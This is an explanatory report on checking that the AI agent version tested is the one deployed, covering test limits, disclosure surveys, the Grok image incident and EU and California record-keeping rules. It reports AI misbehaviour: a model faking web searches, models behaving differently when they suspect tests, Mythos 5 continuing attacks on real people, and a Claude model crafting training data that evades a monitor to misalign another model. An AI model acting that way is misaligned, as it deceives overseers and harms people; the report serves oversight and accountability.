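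- **The claims are representative.** The testers could draw them at random from the claims that employees are likely to submit. Difficult, hand-picked claims are better for finding faults, but the failure rate on them is not the rate in ordinary use.
- **The grader notices every failure.** If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 1.2%.
- **The claims are new to the agent's developers.** Suppose the agent fails on the 212th claim, and the company rewords the prompt and repeats the same 500. A clean result may then show only that the new prompt suits those claims.
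- **The agent behaves the same way in service.** Its memory, its surroundings or a suspicion that it is in a test could all make a difference.

### How well tests predict real use

OpenAI has measured how well a model's behaviour before release predicts its behaviour afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests cover too little, use unrepresentative prompts and are easy for a model to recognise as tests. Instead, they take real conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. After the release, they repeat the count on live conversations.

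The simulation was tested on releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts also covered, predictions from the simulation were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from those prompts.

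The simulation badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, and they suspect the software that generated the simulated replies. A detailed manifest might have shown that this software differed from the live service's, but not that the difference would make calculator hacking so much more common.

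Misbehaviour rates also varied during the life of a single release, and for a typical category this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next. OpenAI updated its system prompts during these periods, so the configuration did not stay fixed. But users' requests also change over time, which can make a model fail more often. For example, the expense agent might make more mistakes in conference season, when employees submit more foreign hotel bills.

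Even very large tests can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it would be about 90%. They suggest testing more of the situations in which failures are likely and then adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for the oversampling, but this works only if the testers know which situations those are.

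### Unsafe agents with correct records

**Tests can miss serious faults and harms.** Patel found that evaluators test most thoroughly where testing is easiest. For example, it is easier to test how a device answers a connection than how it starts one, but the certificate does not show how thoroughly each was tested. Evaluators also tend to check requirements one at a time, so they can miss faults that appear only in combination. The expense agent might pass separate tests for duplicate receipts and changed bank details, yet pay twice when an employee changes banks between submitting two copies of the same receipt. The evaluators may also have overlooked a whole type of harm, such as the agent forwarding an employee's medical receipts to a manager.

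**The agent may get tasks or tools unlike those in the tests.** If the finance department starts sending contractors' invoices to the expense agent, its manifest stays the same even though the testers never tried it on invoices. A new tool would normally change the manifest, but a remote tool can gain functions without its address changing. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that predictions would hold after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

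A model's answers to questions can also be a poor guide to what it does during a long task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues simulated the July incident with several models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (UK AISI, October 2026). Six of the seven models frequently continued an attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. When the question was only whether the target was a real person, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models. In each case the same model answered the question and carried out the task, so an evaluation based only on questions could have given it a good result, and the records would still have matched.

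**Memory can change after release.** If the testers wiped the expense agent's memory before every run, their 0.6% bound applies only to an agent with an empty memory. If the live agent stores the wrong bank details for an employee, it could send all of that employee's later payments to the wrong account, even though it would have made no mistake with an empty memory.

The AISI experiments give some idea of how much stored text can change what the same model does. During long tasks, a model's software replaces older material with a summary of the work so far. Järviniemi and colleagues edited such a summary to make clear that Mythos 5's target was a real person, but the model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. The experiments tested summaries that last for one task, while an agent's memory may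 last for months.

The expense company could test the agent with copies of memories from real use, after removing personal details. It could also limit the memory to facts that a person has approved.

**A model may behave differently when it suspects a test.** Its weights and prompt stay the same, so no digest changes. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks somebody is testing it, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

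Models can recognise many ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts from standard tests and from live use, and asked it to tell them apart. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of tests, and mistook about 5% of the live conversations for tests. Transcripts from simulated deployments looked much more like live use.

It is less clear how often this recognition changes what a model does. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it did not. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the scenes that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to handle safely. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned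 that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but followed the dangerous instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing a model's stated suspicion had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, but also research in which changing a model's awareness of tests did shift its behaviour.

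Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 took fewer unsanctioned actions in AISI's simulations, but they were more likely to suspect that AISI was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

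Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test deserves less weight. The expense agent's evaluation record could include how often the agent mentioned suspecting a test, although it may suspect one without saying so.

**Training data can pass a safety screen and still cause harm.** In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass a monitor but make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The stress test was deliberately one-sided, and nobody deployed the resulting models, so it does not show how often such data reaches models in real use. Harm can also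 be unintended. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier studies in which training on harmless or unrelated data led to broad misalignment.

The build record for a model trained on such data could be complete and accurate, with the correct digest of the dataset and a truthful statement that the data had passed the screen. Testing the finished model might reveal the problem, but only if the tests covered the behaviour the data had changed.

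### What the checks contribute

Provenance checks are still useful because a good test provides little protection if the company deploys a different agent. They would catch the untested prompt in version 8 of the expense agent, and they would have shown that Llama 4 Maverick's ranking belonged to another version. An engineer can cause such a mismatch by accident, for example by copying the wrong file.

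The checks also let people trace a failure to a version. Ristea and Mavroudis compare this with CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Each entry identifies the affected versions, so a company can check whether it is running one. The catalogue shows people which systems need attention, but it does not make the software secure. Similarly, if somebody found that the expense agent with the manifest digest beginning 51c7 misread a common type of receipt, every company running that configuration could stop it or limit its payments. The investigators of Grok's images had no such identifier.

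A build record can help even when the original safety screen failed. If researchers later find harmful material in a dataset, developers can search their build records for the dataset's digest and identify the models they trained on it. Without those records, they might have to test every model for an effect that is hard to detect.

False claims are easier to expose when they concern one exact version. Suppose the company claims that version 51c7 of its agent misdirects no more than 0.6% of payments, and an auditor finds that it misdirected 900 out of 100,000. The claim allows for about 600, and chance is very unlikely to explain the other 300. The company could still argue that the live cases differed from those in the test, but it could not blame another version of the agent. Williams and colleagues want developers to publish the rates they expect before a release and compare them with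 what happens afterwards. Tying each forecast to a digest would make it harder for a developer to say later that the forecast was about a different version.

Evidence about an unchanged version can also accumulate. If the live agent handled 50,000 varied claims and reliable checks found no misdirected payments, the upper bound on the rate of misdirected payments for similar claims would fall from 0.6% to 0.006%. Those checks would have to look for failures directly, since a person who receives money by mistake may not report it. Strictly, the company would have to restart the count whenever it changed the prompt, so a team that releases a new version every week would collect little evidence about any one version.

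### Do the checks create false confidence?

A green tick labelled "verified" shows only that the records match, but people could take it to mean that the agent is safe. Experience with the Common Criteria suggests this danger is real. By the end of an evaluation, the laboratory knows which features it tested thoroughly, how far it searched for vulnerabilities and which configuration it used. Patel argues that the certificate reduces all this to a single bit, "certified", and that buyers then assume the testing was equally thorough everywhere.

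Commercial incentives can make the problem worse. Patel cites research on the economics of certification, including its criticism of letting manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory and its question of whether certification can become "security theatre". An AI company that pays for its own evaluation creates a similar conflict of interest, which a digest does not remove. The danger is plausible, but Patel relies on public records and one evaluator's experience, and does not estimate how often buyers are misled.

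People also trust test results that have no provenance check, so abandoning the checks would not solve the problem. Developers could choose Maverick for its ranking even without a tick. If the company had no check, it would still have the expense agent's test report, but less reason to believe that the report applied to the live agent.

A better answer is to change how the company presents the result. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, a Common Criteria certificate must always come with a report on the evaluation and the security target. That is a sensible rule, but Patel says that buyers rarely open these documents. The most important limits should therefore appear next to the verdict. For the expense agent, the result could read:

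> This is the version tested on October 1. It paid the right person in all 500 simulated claims, but its failure rate on similar claims could still be as high as 0.6%. The tests did not cover contractors' invoices or an agent with stored memories.

This is less reassuring than a simple pass, but the finance department can act on it. For example, it could keep contractors' invoices away from the agent until the testers have tried the agent on them. Patel proposes that certified devices have a command that reports whether they are still in the evaluated configuration. An agent could have a similar command, provided the answer came from attested records and not from the language model.

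Some people will still look only at the verdict, but the company can reduce the harm by basing the agent's permissions on the test results as well as the match. If it lowered the payment limit from €200 to €50 until it had more evidence, 6,000 misdirected payments would cost at most €300,000 instead of €1.2 million. The testers would first need to check that the agent obeyed the lower limit.

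## What can be concluded when records are missing

The expense agent's auditor had three complete records. People outside an AI company rarely have that many. Two surveys published in 2026 measure how much the public can see. One covers companies that provide models, and the other covers finished agents.

### What model providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall compiled a Silent Updates Scorecard on seven hosts and nine companies that sell access to their own models. It has 29 questions about each of the nine companies, such as whether customers can pin a version that will not change and whether safety reports name the exact version tested.

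One author did all the scoring, using only public documents and ordinary customer access, under rules fixed in advance. Every score comes with a quotation from its source. The other author checked the evidence but did not score the companies separately, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. When no company met a criterion, they searched archived pages and technical documentation for a counterexample. This search was worth doing because the most striking result is a zero, which a single counterexample would overturn.

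| What the public can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Instructions for pinning a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases lead to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the one tested | 0 |

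Anthropic partly succeeds in linking its evaluations to the model it released. It says it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is a cautious way to estimate danger, but that figure may not belong to the model that customers use.

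The standard in the row showing zero is demanding, since a provider could meet it only with something like runtime attestation. The result in the row above is harder to excuse. Eight of the nine providers did not name the snapshot in a safety report, which would take only one line of text.

OpenAI published a forty-page system card (a safety report on a released model) for GPT-5, with scores for several variants in each category of harmful content. The card is otherwise thorough, but OpenAI did not specify in it which snapshot produced which scores. It lists the tested systems as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An auditor who sends a request and gets that dated name back therefore can't look it up in the card. The auditor might guess from the date that it is the launch version, but the card covers more than one system,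 and a guess can't support a verdict of "consistent". The auditor can't use OpenAI's usage policies to identify the match either, because they apply to the whole service and not to particular snapshots.

The auditor could try to fill the gap by repeating the tests on the dated snapshot. But OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking for competing systems, and six of the nine providers have either an explicit limit on benchmarking or a broader ban on competing uses that might cover it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage score on the Scorecard, has one of the plainest prohibitions. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

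Abraham and Bucknall warn that a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not misconduct. OpenAI almost certainly knows which snapshot it tested, but the Scorecard measures what outsiders can find out.

### What agent developers publish

Most agents are built on another developer's model, and less information is public about the agents than about the models. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used or commercially important agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including eight on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those eight categories.

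Safety entries were most often empty for agents that businesses configure for their own work (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%). Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only the four with their own system cards had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

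Some entries may be blank even though the information exists. Staufer and colleagues read documents only in English and Mandarin. They gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. The Index's website still covers information only up to December 31, 2025, so it leaves out anything developers have published since.

Part of the explanation is that no single company controls a whole agent, so each company involved can truthfully say that part of the evaluation is another's responsibility. HubSpot's Breeze, a service for building business agents, runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot writes the templates and the software that coordinates each agent, and the customer fills in the instructions and decides which actions need approval. OpenAI can test the model, but it doesn't know what the customer will connect to it. HubSpot can test a template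 but not every agent that customers make from it. The customer can test the finished agent but can't inspect the model, which Breeze selects automatically.

Split control can't explain all the missing safety information. Manus and Moonshot AI had the least, with one entry out of eight each, even though Moonshot trains its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which control both the model and the surrounding software of their agents, account for three of the four system cards. A company with that control can evaluate the whole agent and publish the results, but it still has to choose to do so.

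### When one record is missing

If the expense agent's auditor lacks one of the three records, the verdict on the full comparison is "undetermined". The auditor can still draw narrower conclusions from the other two, and these depend on which record is missing.

If the build record is missing but the evaluation and deployment records contain the same manifest digest, the test results still apply to the live agent. However, the auditor can't tell who approved the prompt, whether the package includes a library with a known flaw, or what data the developer used to train the model. If that data included the test questions, a good score shows little, and only a record of the training data would reveal that.

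Some of the missing information can be recovered. The company can scan the finished container for the libraries inside it, and it can rebuild the package from the source code it believes it used. Ristea and Mavroudis describe *reproducible builds*, in which the same inputs always produce the same bytes. If the expense agent's build is reproducible and the rebuilt image matches the live one, the auditor has good evidence of which source code the live image came from. A mismatch is less informative, since a different compiler or a newer library would also change the bytes. Neither method shows who approved the source code or what is inside a hosted model.

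If only the evaluation record is missing, the auditor knows exactly what is running and where it came from, but has no evidence about how it behaves. This is the easiest gap to fill, because someone can test the agent now. The digest identifies the configuration, so a test in December is also evidence about the payments that the same configuration made in October, as long as the parts the digest doesn't cover have not changed. Delaying the test is risky because the provider may retire the model's snapshot, which would make the old configuration impossible to run.

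The agent's history can help too. Two months of payments that match the bank's list and employees' claims are evidence of how the agent behaves, even if nobody planned them as a test. The model provider's published safety results are a poor substitute for this history, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such results could give buyers and regulators false assurance.

If the deployment record is missing, the auditor can conclude that the company built version 8 and that the testers examined it, but not that version 8 was the one paying expenses on October 14. Logging the digest from today would identify the version running from now on, but neither that nor a new test would establish which version was running in October.

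Matching checks before and after a gap in the records do not prove that the system stayed the same during the gap, because a system can change and then change back, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

The best substitutes for missing records are traces that other parties kept. The bank has its list of payments. The model provider may have logs of requests, and the responses that the company saved may include the name of a model snapshot. A website that the agent visited can also have useful logs, at least for ChatGPT Agent, one of the 30 agents in the Index. ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests, and the website can check each signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. The website's log can then show that ChatGPT Agent sent a particular request, regardless of what its user says. But the signature doesn't identify the prompt, model version or filters behind the request.

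**No link between the records.** Sometimes all three records exist and only the shared identifier is missing, as with GPT-5. Suppose the expense agent's test report identifies the version only as "the October release", and the deployment log contains only a digest beginning 9e04. The auditor can conclude that some version passed the test and that the build with the 9e04 digest is running, but not that they are the same version.

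If the testers kept a copy of the whole configuration, they can compute its digest now and compare. If they didn't, the auditor can try to work from dates, since a complete list of builds might show that only one version existed when the test took place. The developer could also sign a statement that "the October release" means 9e04, which would at least make it responsible for the claim. Running the old test again on the live agent gives only weak evidence, because two different versions can get the same score. A link that the testers could have copied in a moment when writing their report may be impossible to restore a year later.

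### Records that nobody made and records that somebody withheld

When a company shows no test result, it may have run no test, lost the result or decided not to publish it. An outsider can't tell which of these happened, though they call for different responses. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they confirmed that something doesn't exist.

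Silence is still some evidence. Imagine 100 companies that each sell an expense agent. Eighty have tested theirs for duplicate payments, and 60 got good results while 20 got bad ones. Of the 60 with good results, 54 publish them. Of the 20 with bad results, only 2 do. A buyer then finds 44 companies with nothing to show:

- 20 that never ran the test
- 6 that are holding back a good result
- 18 that are holding back a bad one

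In an invented example, 44 companies publish no test result, but 24 of them ran the test and 18 of those got a bad result. The chance that a silent company is hiding a bad result is therefore 18 in 44, or 41%. If a buyer learns that the company ran the test, the chance rises to 18 in 24, or 75%. Knowing that a test took place is useful even without knowing the result.

The existence of an unpublished test sometimes becomes public by accident or in a sales pitch. HubSpot discloses that a security firm, PacketLabs, carried out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on Breeze, but publishes neither the method nor the results. It would be unfair to assume that a company in this position is hiding bad results, because it may withhold a security report that describes flaws attackers could use, or withhold test questions so that nobody can train a model on them. In those cases it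 can publish the date of the test and a digest of the report, and show the full report to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

### Numbered runs and tests registered in advance

A company that publishes only its best test result can mislead buyers even if the published record is accurate and its signature is valid. Suppose an agent sends 1 payment in 100 to the wrong person. It has a 5% chance of completing a test of 300 claims without an error. But if the company runs 20 such tests, each with new claims, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one error-free result to publish.

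An auditor can detect missing runs if the runs are numbered. The testing software gives each run the next number as soon as it starts and sends that number to a log that the company doesn't control. A reader who sees "run 14" will ask about the 13 earlier runs. If the company shows an auditor runs 1 to 13 and 15 to 20, the auditor knows that run 14 is missing, but not what was in it.

The outside log is necessary because a company that kept its own numbers could delete a run and renumber the rest. The company could also present runs 1 to 14 as the complete set after doing 20, but the outside log would list all 20. A test done on a computer without the numbering software won't appear in any log. An independent laboratory can make that harder by keeping the test claims secret, so that the company can't run the real test without the laboratory's knowledge.

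The same idea applies to changes in a deployed model. Abraham and Bucknall propose measuring a *coverage gap*, the share of deployed versions that have no entry in the provider's changelog. They leave this to later work because it would require watching each provider for a long time. Consecutive version numbers would make the gap much easier to measure, because anyone could see that a changelog that went from version 11 to version 13 was missing an entry. With dated names, readers can't tell whether there was another version between two entries.

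Registering a test in advance helps readers notice when a result is missing. Before testing the expense agent, the testers would publish the agent's manifest digest, a digest of the test set, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the deadline for publishing the result. If nothing appears by then, readers know which result to ask for. Medical researchers register clinical trials for similar reasons.

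Registration also commits the testers to one way of counting repeated attempts, so the company can't pick the most flattering score afterwards.

A company can get around registration by trying the test privately first and registering it only when the agent seems likely to pass. It may also abandon a registered test for an innocent reason, such as retiring the agent. Registration therefore works best when the laboratory registers the test and the company has to explain every test it drops.

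### Grok after the images appeared

Missing records are harder to replace in an investigation after serious harm, and more depends on them. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to undress the people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

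People can judge such images unlawful without a manifest, but the images don't show which part of Grok failed. A new version of the model might have been more willing to produce them, somebody might have removed a filter, or users might have discovered something that had been possible for months. Because outsiders could not tell which version was responsible, Ristea and Mavroudis consider the audit trail effectively broken. Testing Grok now would show what the current version does, but not what has changed since December 2025 or whether users in every country received the same fix.

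The cause matters for deciding who is responsible. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the company formerly called xAI on November 23, 2026. Virginia's complaint alleges that the defendants "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users. Dated manifests with a separate digest for each filter would be strong evidence on this point because they would show whether a filter disappeared and on what day. Approval records for the change could show who made the decision. Without these records, the states will have to rely more on internal messages and witnesses.

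Evaluation records may also have gaps. Large platforms in the EU have to assess the risks of their services, and X has produced three annual risk reports. Vergnolle found that none of them covers Grok, the component that caused the harm, and that one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X was required to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

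X may still have assessed Grok in some other document. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had carried out a specific risk assessment for Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them. X might have written no assessment, written one too late, or written one without sending it. An outsider can't tell which happened, but the Commission can demand the documents.

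### What investigators can recover

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, set out what an investigator can still collect after an incident. They rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear, adapting a rule from ordinary computer forensics that the most fragile evidence comes first. Applied to the expense agent, the ranking looks like this:

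| Evidence, most fragile first | What happens to it | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory of the chip running the model | Another request may overwrite it | Model provider |
| Full text given to the model, including prompt and receipt | Disappears with the request unless somebody logs it | Company and provider |
| Messages and tool calls in transit | Disappear unless somebody is recording the network | Company and bank |
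| Memory of the server running the agent | Recoverable in principle, though the tools are poor | Company |
| Logs of requests and replies | Survive if logging was on | Company and provider |
| Documents that the agent searches | Survive but keep changing | Company |
| Traces of the agent's actions, and its stored memory | Survive if the software saves them | Company |
| Model weights | Stable | Provider |
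| Training data and history | Most stable | Whoever trained the model |

The evidence that best explains a failure is often listed at the bottom of the table and held by the provider, but a customer or a member of the public is usually the first to notice the harm. The evidence at the top of the table is gone before anyone knows there is something to investigate, unless the operator had arranged to save it.

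Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how access affects what each party can conclude. A financial firm's agent starts recommending a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, which has the weights and the training data, traces the recommendations to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has its logs, its prompts and the documents that the agent searched. It can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator has only the agent's answers. It can show that the agent behaved harmfully but can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs, and it then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

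The three levels of confidence seem too neat. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and should count as indicators, not proof. The provider may also have the most to lose from an honest answer, so its better access must be weighed against its interest in the result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tried their procedure on a set of real investigations.

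Their most useful proposal is a record they call *model version attestation*. It would link an observed action and its time to the model version, configuration, searched documents and serving conditions that produced it. Sokolov's experiment with signed quotes was a small step toward this, although it used a stand-in for the model. If every image from Grok had carried such a record, investigators could have sorted the images by version and checked whether the problem began with a particular change. They would also have known which versions to ask xAI about.

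Before opening its investigation, the European Commission tried to preserve evidence by ordering X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports that this extended an earlier order about X's algorithms.

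A retention order protects the lower rows of the table, along with any existing emails and assessments. It can't recover requests that nobody logged in December 2025 or a version history that nobody kept. The investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote on December 3, 2026, four weeks before the retention period was due to end, so the Commission will have to extend the order if it hasn't already.

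## Who must keep the records and who may check them

A retention order can only preserve records that exist. Laws in the EU and California now require companies to create some records in advance, but few of the rules require a company to show that the version it tested is the version it runs.

| Rules | Who must follow them, and from when | Main records | Do they link the tested version to the deployed one? |
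|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Technical documentation, test reports, event logs | Partly: the provider must identify the system it assessed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers, since August 2, 2025 | Technical documentation, including test results | No |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Model documentation and, for the most capable models, risk reports | Partly: the records must cover the versions on the market |
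| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, since January 1, 2026 | Public report on each new or substantially modified model | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Companies that take part | The government has published no list | Unknown |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's strictest record-keeping duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The expense agent is probably not high-risk while it only checks receipts and pays claims. It would probably become high-risk if the company also used it to judge employees' conduct, because that category includes systems that monitor and evaluate people at work. The company would then be both the *provider*, which is responsible for the system's design, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

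As provider, the company would have to write technical documentation before putting the agent into service. The documentation would give the agent's version and its relation to earlier versions, describe the tests, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The company would also sign a declaration that the agent meets the Act's requirements, with an unambiguous reference for identifying and tracing the agent. It would have to keep the documentation and the declaration for ten years.

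A manifest digest would be a good reference of this kind, but a name and version number might also be enough. The Act also does not expressly require each test report to carry the same reference as the declaration. A company could therefore hold a complete file and still be unable to show which prompt its testers used.

The agent would also have to log events automatically throughout its life, so that the company could spot risks and substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, so the expense agent's log would not necessarily name the version that was running. Test reports must also be kept longer than logs. If an employee complained after eight months, the company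 would still have its test reports but might have lawfully deleted the only evidence of which version had handled the claim.

One rule that would help in a case like Grok's requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate any serious incident, and to inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The EU had planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts. Amendments in 2026 postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

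### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. The AI Act defines this as a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The exemption for planned changes resembles the auditor's list of acceptable differences. If the company had described a future prompt edit in its first assessment and shown that the agent would still comply, it could make the edit without a new assessment. Version 8 of the expense agent's prompt was not planned, so the company would be the first to judge whether accepting a second receipt affects the agent's accuracy or its compliance with another legal requirement. If it decided that the change was minor, it could run version 8 relying on the tests of version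 7. The auditor's verdict would still be "contradictory", but the company might not have broken the law.

A change by the model's host is harder to fit into this scheme, because the expense company may not know about it. But the Act requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs. The company could use that agreement to require notice before its host changes anything it runs under the snapshot's name.

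### General-purpose models in the EU

The host comes under the rules for *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2, 2025, providers of these models have had to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including test results, and show it to the authorities on request. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them for dangers such as helping people develop biological weapons.

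The EU's voluntary code of practice gives providers a way to show that they comply. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The code's documentation form comes close to a provenance check. It has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available, such as a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files or a web address if it offers the model as a service. Anyone with the files could check them against the hash, but the web address identifies only where requests go, like the agent addresses in AgentHub's manifests.

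For models with systemic risk, signatories also send the EU's AI Office a *Model Report*, which describes the versions on the market, the evaluations and why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update it if they have reason to believe that something, such as further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer, has materially undermined that justification. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Each update needs a version number, which identifies the report rather than the model.

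This duty to re-test covers more than the weights, but it depends on the provider noticing that a change matters. OpenAI expected the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to be only subtly different, so it would have had little reason to update a report before launch. The public may not see the full report, since signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

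### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also use the report to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the part outside evaluators played.

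The law requires a large developer to justify material changes to its published safety framework, not to its model, so Ristea and Mavroudis overstate it when they summarise it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification. The law also does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report, so the developer sets its own threshold.

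SB 53 does not require the report to name the exact version behind each result, so GPT-5's system card could meet the requirement even though it names no dated snapshot. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that chose to publish a digest would have a legal as well as a reputational reason to publish the right one.

### Can the US government tell which model it tested?

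The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis from October 2026 describes the result as a licensing system in practice. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

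In a month, the developer may train the model further, rewrite the system prompt or adjust the filters, and it should make such changes if the government's tests reveal a fault. Tests that are better at finding faults therefore make it less likely that the released version will be the one the government examined.

To detect a change, the government would need a digest of the model it tested. It could compute one itself only if it received the weights; otherwise it would have to rely on the company or the hardware to provide it. On release day, it could compare that digest with one from the live service, or at least resend some of its test prompts. Either check would be of limited use unless it also covered the filters, because the government may have tested a version without them.

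It is unclear whether the government does any of this. The Information reported in early November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A pre-release safety test should require at least the written confirmation that Arena demands for a ranking.

### Three triggers for disclosure and re-testing

The terms "substantial modification", "materially undermined" and "substantially modified" all leave a company to decide how much change is too much. Abraham and Bucknall note that the Commission's guidelines give one numerical threshold, but it is based on computing power and applies mainly to further training. Somebody who modifies another company's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, a threshold that a new system prompt can't reach because it involves no training.

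Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague terms with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must then do | A possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full | An update makes the model much better at finding software flaws |
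| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the documentation | A model more often breaks the format that customers' software expects |
| Component | A change to a prompt, classifier, document search, routing, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time | The provider removes a filter on image requests |

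The component trigger would help provenance checks most, because it applies to a change even if nobody has measured an effect. It would also have applied to OpenAI's Sunday edit to GPT-4o's system prompt. But the proposed list covers parts of the deployment, not the weights. The new GPT-4o model might have set off none of the three triggers if the fixed prompts had contained nothing that invited flattery. Adding any change of weights to the list would close that gap with little extra work, since a provider knows when it has installed a new model.

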